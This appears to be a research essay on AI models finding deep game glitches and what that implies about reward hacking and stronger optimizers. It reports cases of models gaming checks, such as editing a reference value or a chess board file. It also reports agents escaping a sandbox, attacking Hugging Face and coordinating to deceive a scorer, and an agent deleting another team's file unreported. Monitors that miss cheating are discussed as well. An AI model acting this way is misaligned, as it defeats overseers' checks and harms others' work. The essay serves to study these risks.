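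The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Most of the human help was practical, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the central idea as infeasible before another found how to use it. threecreepio was similarly too pessimistic at first about the graphics chip's registers.

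A second project shows that a model may also need someone to insist that the search is worthwhile. Anthropic asked the same model to improve on the best attacks against a weakened form of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind. At first the model wrote that the problem was too hard, and it later tried to switch to an easier target. A researcher repeatedly told it to continue and to look for something new. The model eventually found a way to make an attack on seven of the method's ten rounds 200 to 800 times faster, though this does not threaten the full method.

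Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. A game glitch is usually much easier to check, because anyone with the inputs can play them back in an emulator and see whether the glitch happens. So if models begin to propose many glitches, checking them should be less of a bottleneck than in cryptography.

The HAWK flaw is in the method's mathematics rather than in a program. The model could read published work on the problem and run its own calculations. It did not have to guide an enemy into a particular slot or wait for a fireball to cross the screen. The result is strong evidence that models can find deep flaws that experts have missed, but it provides little evidence about whether they can carry out a long setup in a game.

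Network attacks involve more steps, in an environment that responds to what the model does. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier one, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. Both Astra models took it over without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

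Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions were favorable because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

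These runs show that models can complete long sequences of actions that nobody has laid out for them. But an attacker who gets into one computer can usually tell that it has worked and use that computer to reach others, whereas the first overflow in *The Lost Levels* gives no visible sign of progress.

These models are also limited in what they can break. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the model had a 39 percent success rate on challenges rated hard and solved none in the top category, Elite.

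### Is code access the reason?

It is tempting to compare the three frames that GPT-5.6 Sol saved in *Super Mario Bros.* with the *NetHack* glitch and conclude that reading the code made the difference. Both models belong to the GPT-5.6 series, but much else differed:

| | Editing a Mario run | Finding the *NetHack* crash |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue |
| Task | Finish the game sooner | Find a bug that could break the game |
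| Information | A list of inputs and its finishing frame | Very probably the program's code |
| Game | About 40 years old | A version about three months old |
| Timing | Every frame matters | The game waits for each key |
| Result | Three frames saved | Duplicated items |

Thacker calls the kind of bug he wanted "white-box", a term for testing in which the tester can see how a program works inside. He doesn't say which files the model read. He also calls the model a hacking model, so it may have been better suited to finding bugs than the version that edited the Mario run.

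The instructions may matter as much as access to the code. The agents in SpeedrunBench were told to produce a faster run, and they made runs faster, whereas Thacker asked for a way to break the game. A model without access to the code might have found more bugs in *Super Mario Bros.* if someone had asked it to look for crashes and told it when one occurred.

Success stories are also easier to find than failures, because people whose models found nothing useful have less reason to write about it. Thacker wrote about a search that worked within hours. That one case shows that a model can find such a glitch, but not how often it would.

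Even so, code access would probably help. It gave threecreepio a target for each byte of the *Lost Levels* payload. In *NetHack*, the code shows that the game saves the level before it updates the character. A player who only watched the screen would have to guess this or discover it through a chance crash at the right moment. FuzzingBrain V2's results in ordinary software also suggest that code access helps.

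Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether reading the code helps a language model find a deep glitch. Such a test would give the same model the same old game with and without the disassembly, and allow the same number of trials each way. The glitch would have to be one that people discovered after the model's training ended, because otherwise the model might reproduce it from its training data.

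### Console games

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a language model finding a deep glitch in a commercial console game. Play4Me's *AI Speedrunning Tools Are Here and the Community Is Divided* (2026) reports that an AI tool found previously unknown sequence breaks, which are ways to skip part of a game's intended order, in two classic platform games. The blog gives no source, so the discovery is unconfirmed.

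Marshall's *AI*, an essay on the future of speedrunning, describes a machine-learning agent that found a route people had missed in the racing game *Trackmania*. The YouTuber Linesight trained the agent, which used the faster route to beat a six-year-old record on A02, a ten-year-old track that thousands of people had tried to perfect. But the agent was not a language model, and the route was not a deep glitch, because a shorter route improves the time in the same race.

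Language models have made faster progress on reading the code of old games. A common approach is decompilation, which turns a game's machine code back into a language that programmers can read more easily. In a matching decompilation, the new code must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original. Such code would be useful for glitch hunting because it keeps the original's mistakes.

The best-documented example is the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis describes leaving Claude to work through the game's functions, the small routines that make up a program, for more than eight hours at a time. He made more progress this way in three weeks than in the previous three months.

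Lewis writes in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that coding agents helped him raise the share of matched code from about 25 percent to 58 percent, and that changes to his methods brought it to around 75 percent. Progress then almost stopped. Claude more or less gave up on functions of over 1,000 instructions and also had trouble with graphics and mathematics. Both Lewis and Claude failed for months to match one function of only 86 instructions.

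Lewis also tried combining the model with blind search. Once a function was more than 95 percent correct, a program called a permuter made millions of small random changes to look for a perfect match. It often raised the percentage by making the code worse, for example by deleting a step from the original. Claude then built on these changes and moved further from the solution, and Lewis eventually removed the permuter. Similarly, playfun kept Mario stuck on a ledge in *Super Mario Bros.* by pursuing small gains.

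In another case, Claude couldn't make a function match, so it changed the reference value that Lewis's software used to check the result. This was shallow specification gaming, since one edit made the check pass immediately although the code was still wrong. Lewis had to undo all the work that followed and added a rule that blocked changes to the value.

Lewis reports in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that the project reached its goal in a little under two years, and he credits the community of human decompilers above any model. He expects the code to help people modify the game, adapt it to other machines and understand how it works, but he doesn't mention glitch hunting. The closest thing to a glitch discovery was a previously unknown cheat code, a feature the developers added on purpose, which he noticed while documenting the game's cheat codes.

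Other projects have produced similar finds. In *We pointed Claude at raw binary files*, Claude reconstructed the program, graphics and levels of a puzzle game about forty years old from its raw files. The level data contained words and pictures, such as hearts and skulls, that players would not have noticed, though these too were deliberate.

At least one model has found a mistake in code from the same period. Slashdot's *Claude AI Finds Bugs In Microsoft CTO's 40-Year-Old Apple II Code* (2026) describes a program that looked for a line and continued without checking the flag that the processor sets when the line is missing. The Apple II's processor belongs to the same family as the one in the original Nintendo console, and the mistake resembles the missing limit in *The Lost Levels*.

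A model that can notice one of these missing checks could plausibly notice the other, but that would not be enough to produce a glitch that players can use. To exploit the same error in the original *Super Mario Bros.*, a model would also have to work out which enemies each level can load, move them into the right slots and test the result in an emulator, which took threecreepio months.

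## What does the gap tell us about stronger optimizers?

Developers can test an environment by running an agent in it and watching for suspicious scores, but an exploit may exist even if the agent doesn't find one. We can see this in games whose bugs people already know. None of the best results from Go-Explore's better-informed runs in *Montezuma's Revenge* used the treasure room curse, and two of the three networks that learned *Q\*bert* never found the endless bonus. Someone who saw only those results would not have learned of either bug.

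### What a failed search is worth

A failed search is still evidence, and how much depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an environment contains an exploit, and let *d* be the chance that the agent would find it if it were there. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that an exploit exists is

(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

| Chance of finding an existing exploit (*d*) | Chance that one exists after a failed search |
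|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 49.7% |

*d* may be high for a shallow exploit, in which case the developer learns a lot, but it may be close to zero for a deep one, which leaves the developer almost as uncertain as before.

A search that covers every possibility is an exception, but brute force is practical only for very short stretches of play.

A developer could estimate *d* by collecting games with known glitches of different depths, giving the agent the same tools and computing time it will have in the real test, and counting how many glitches it finds. With 95 percent confidence, *d* for glitches of a given kind is at least 86 percent if the agent finds all 20 in a sample, and at most 14 percent if it finds none. Results for each depth would show roughly how deep a glitch the agent can find.

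Language models complicate this because they may have read about famous glitches. The developer can avoid the problem by planting new flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a well-known set of programming and command-line tasks. Software can detect when an agent uses a planted flaw, so counting these uses doesn't depend on human inspectors or a language model judge, both of which can be unreliable.

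The estimate applies only to flaws like those in the sample, which are either flaws someone thought to plant or glitches people have already found. A test built from the glitches known in 2025 would not have included the 2026 Mario glitch, which corrupts a different byte from the one corrupted in *The Lost Levels*.

A stronger agent can also succeed where an earlier one failed. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the hardest test network of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run.

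### Sudden shifts in behavior

It seems natural to expect stronger optimizers to find deeper exploits. The classic experiment on this is in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which studies reward hacking, another name for specification gaming in agents that learn from rewards.

The researchers used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each task, they defined a true reward, which described what they wanted, and at least one proxy reward, which left something out or gave it the wrong weight. They trained agents on the proxy and judged them by the true reward. To make the agents stronger, they mainly enlarged the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

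| Task | Proxy rewards | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short travel times but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars at the entrance and never merged them.

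For example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and another is waiting to merge. If it merges and every car drives at 25 meters per second, the average speed is 25. If it stops and the others drive at 30, the average is (20 × 30 + 0)/21, or about 28.6. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition. At a certain network size, the proxy reward rose quickly and the true reward dropped, with little warning in the results for smaller networks. They conclude that extrapolating a trend is not enough to predict when agents will start to exploit a reward.

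More precise control had a similar effect. The researchers rounded the agents' acceleration commands in the traffic task to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. Frame skip also limits precision, so removing it to give agents a fair chance at deep glitches might bring out other exploits.

In *Riverraid*, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found an actual bug in the game that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. A plane that never moves is safe but scores nothing, so an agent playing for points would have had no use for the bug. Speedrunners with unusual goals also find glitches because those goals make the glitches useful.

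Four of the nine proxies, however, did no harm as the networks grew, and in *Riverraid* better flying raised both rewards. None of the exploits was a deep glitch. Stopping a car, for example, takes no long setup or exact timing. The study therefore supports the claim that stronger agents find new exploits, sometimes abruptly, more than the claim that they find deeper ones.

There is a separate reason to expect deep exploits to appear abruptly. Suppose an exploit works only if the agent gets every step right, and its chance of success is the same at each step:

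| Chance at each step | Two-step exploit | Twenty-step exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | About 1 in a million |
| 70% | 49% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 81% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

As an agent gets steadily better at each step, its success rate on the short exploit rises steadily. The long exploit almost never succeeds until the agent is very reliable, and then it succeeds often. However, this assumes that the agent knows or can work out what each step should be. An agent that can't see the byte at $15 may become much better at playing *The Lost Levels* without becoming any more likely to fill that byte on purpose.

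### Could a monitor catch the change?

If exploits appear suddenly, developers might watch for strange behavior instead of trying to predict it. Pan and colleagues tested three simple detectors, which compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent that people had checked. In the best result on any task, a detector ranked a problematic agent above an acceptable one about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task.

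Another proposal is to use games to practice detecting exploits. A program would look for sudden jumps in a character's position, score or inventory, and developers would then use similar checks on AI agents in simulations. The reasoning is that a player who exploits a game's glitches resembles an agent that exploits flaws in a simulation instead of learning the task.

Critics reply that an agent might learn to avoid the detector. They also argue that if human feedback can teach a program to recognize something as vague as a glitch, developers could use that feedback to train the agent directly, and if it can't, the detector won't work. Still, an extra check that takes little effort may be worth having even if it adds little. But a check for sudden jumps would react late to a deep glitch. In *The Lost Levels*, it could detect that the ending started too soon, but not the overflow that made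 this possible.

A detector also can't separate bad shortcuts from useful ones. Some tricks that look like glitches give people what they want, such as jumping to the credits in an "any percent" run, so an agent that avoided all of them would lose those benefits.

### Reward hacking by frontier models

In 2025, the research group Palisade asked language models to beat a chess engine that was too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 never won by playing normally but hacked the environment in 88 percent of its runs by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs.

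Editing the board is a short exploit with an immediate payoff. Unlike the *CoastRunners* loop, it lies outside the game's moves. An agent that could only move chess pieces would never have found it, however strong it was, so part of the change since the older experiments comes from giving models access to files and commands.

More recent models cheat too. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* covers AISI's tests of five models on security tasks in July 2026. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. Nobody had specifically told the models to cheat. When asked afterward, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder adds that GPT-5.6 Sol would raise concerns about a prohibited action and then carry it out.

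The longest case happened by accident that same month. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. This resembles a glitch-hunting community more than a single agent circling a lagoon. It also took many more steps than the chess hack, although an attacker usually gets some sign that a break-in has worked.

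Published cases probably overrepresent cheats that are easy to recognize. AISI used a language model to monitor the runs and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cheating. In its review of agents' records, NIST, the US standards agency, had people check each successful cheat, but it warns that its tool may have missed others. According to The Decoder, AISI expects that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

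These results show that models will take unintended routes to a goal when they have the means, but not that greater strength always makes this worse. A stronger agent may have less need of an exploit, like the better-informed version of Go-Explore. A chess program strong enough to beat the engine would not have needed to edit the board.

### Knowledge from outside the game

People who discuss AI safety disagree about whether speedruns are a useful guide to stronger optimizers. Some recommend convoluted glitches as a way to imagine strong optimization. A group of experts working together can do what none of them could do alone, which makes the group a rough model of a slightly superhuman system. The glitches such groups find also illustrate the difference between a program that works in normal use and one that is secure, meaning it behaves well even when someone deliberately pushes it into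 the states most likely to break it.

The objection is that glitch hunters know things that nobody inside the game could know, such as the game's disassembled code. An AI system in the real world has no comparable listing of the laws of physics with the mistakes marked, so on this view the comparison would hold only if our world were a simulation that an AI could break out of.

Evolutionary and RL methods have found exploits from inside games, without any description of how the games work, which is one reply to the objection. But most of those exploits are shallow, and the long *Lost Levels* and *Super Mario Bros.* glitches came from people who could read code and memory. The agents' record therefore supports the objection as far as depth is concerned.

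A better reply is that much of what AI systems act on is software, which often comes with readable code. The model that helped Thacker find the *NetHack* crash was in much the same position as a glitch hunter with a disassembly. How well the comparison with old games holds in a particular setting depends on which of their features it shares.

| Setting | Retry from the same state? | Same input, same result? | Can an attacker read how it works? | Does it stay the same? |
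|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old console game | Yes, in an emulator | Yes, in an emulator | Yes, from the disassembly | Yes |
| Program on the attacker's own computer | Yes | Usually | Often | Until an update |
| Environment for training AI | Yes, at each restart | Usually | Often only in part | Until the developers change it |
| A company's live network | Rarely | Often | Only in part | No, defenders may respond |
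| Laboratory, factory or road | No | Only roughly | Through measurement and theory | No |

A copy of a program is nearly as good a target as a game, because an attacker can crash it a million times in private, learn from each crash and then use the finished exploit once against someone else's copy. The *NetHack* glitch followed this pattern until the developers fixed the bug, whereas games from 1985 no longer receive fixes.

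An optimizer gets far fewer attempts in the physical world. A failed experiment may use up materials, break equipment or alert somebody. Simulators partly solve this problem. The agents that stopped cars from merging learned to do so in a simulator, but the same trick would also raise the average speed on a real highway. The frozen plane in *Riverraid*, by contrast, is an error in the simulation and would be useless anywhere else. So practice in a simulator helps an optimizer find real exploits only to the extent that the simulator models the relevant details accurately.

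Settings also differ in how easy it is to tell whether an attempt has worked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that RL has driven progress in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. RL is harder to apply where success is unclear or slow to confirm. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI systems, and staff at the evaluator METR found none of the tests useful. A glitch that ends the game is very easy to check, but the value of an odd clue along the way, such as one empty enemy slot, is much closer to a matter of judgment.

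### Ability and inclination

A model may be able to find an exploit and still not use it. This distinction hardly applies to the *CoastRunners* agent, because its training reinforced any behavior that earned points. Language models can identify an exploit as against the rules and not use it, but how often they do this varies greatly from model to model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, the company reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal explains that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

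| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences in the table mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be noise, and it doesn't follow ability. GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated least, took over AISI's network in all 12 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than the older Claude Opus 5.

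A low rate is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show that a model is unable to find deep exploits. A person can ask for one, as Thacker did, and a model that would never cheat on its own may treat the request as a legitimate task. Studios and developers can use such a model to look for flaws, but so can attackers if its safeguards allow it.

The rate also depends on the situation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulated security tests.

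Other agents can have an even larger effect on how often an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Cheating meant passing an automatic check without properly doing the task, and the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed.

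Rejecting the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

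Vaid's agents were copying simple cheats, but sharing may matter more for deep ones, which are hard to find but often much easier to repeat. LuigiSidekick's crash was useless until other people saw the clip, and a single *Q\*bert* recording was enough for a player to learn the endless bonus. If a thousand agents share what they find, even the rarest discovery becomes available to all of them, so the average agent's ability is a poor guide to what the group can do.

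Training can also change a model's inclinations. Faisal cites Anthropic research published in August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. An undetected flaw in a training environment could therefore do lasting damage even if the exploit it allows works nowhere else.

### Comparing four days of work with METR's time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

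The *Lost Levels* team went from an unexplained crash to a finished run in four days. Nobody has published how many hours this took. If three people each worked four to eight hours a day, the total was 48 to 96 hours. The time until models reach a task of *h* hours would then be

3.6 × log₂(*h*/27) months.

This gives about 3 months for 48 hours and 6.6 months for 96 hours, or sometime between February and June 2027. The first working payload was ready about a day after Simplistic6502 noticed the crash, so agents may already be able to do that part.

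The comparison is loose for several reasons, starting with the choice of people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its times on skilled professionals who are new to the project, more like freelancers than long-time employees. The *Lost Levels* team had spent years with these games. If an able programmer who had never studied them needed ten times as long, the date would be a year later.

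METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and its own tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Working out a payload from a disassembly is close to those tasks, but getting a firebar into slot 4 while Mario dodges enemies is not, and the SpeedrunBench results suggest that models are weaker at that kind of work.

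Retries shift the estimate in the other direction. A 50 percent success rate is a strict standard for a glitch hunter, who needs to succeed only once and can check the result in an emulator. If a model had a 10 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, it would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

The horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months.

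Forecasts of the horizons have also gone wrong quickly. Cotra guessed in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66, and Cotra thought the guess was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to that guess, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so we can't tell from the two numbers whether the guess was too low.

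A reasonable forecast is that by the end of 2027, a public model will have turned an unexplained crash in an old console game into ACE, given an emulator, a disassembly and a recording of the crash. This could happen within months, or could already have happened without anyone publishing it. A glitch like the 2026 one in *Super Mario Bros.* would probably take longer. If that project took 500 hours of expert work, the same formula gives early 2028, without allowing for the experts' experience.

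The formula can't be used to predict when agents would have an accident like the one that started the *Lost Levels* find. METR doesn't count a search as a long task if many workers could split it, and many people had been playing the game separately for decades before one of them posted the crash. For agents, finding such a crash depends less on how long a task each one can complete than on how many of them play, how differently they behave, and whether anyone records anything strange that happens in the game.
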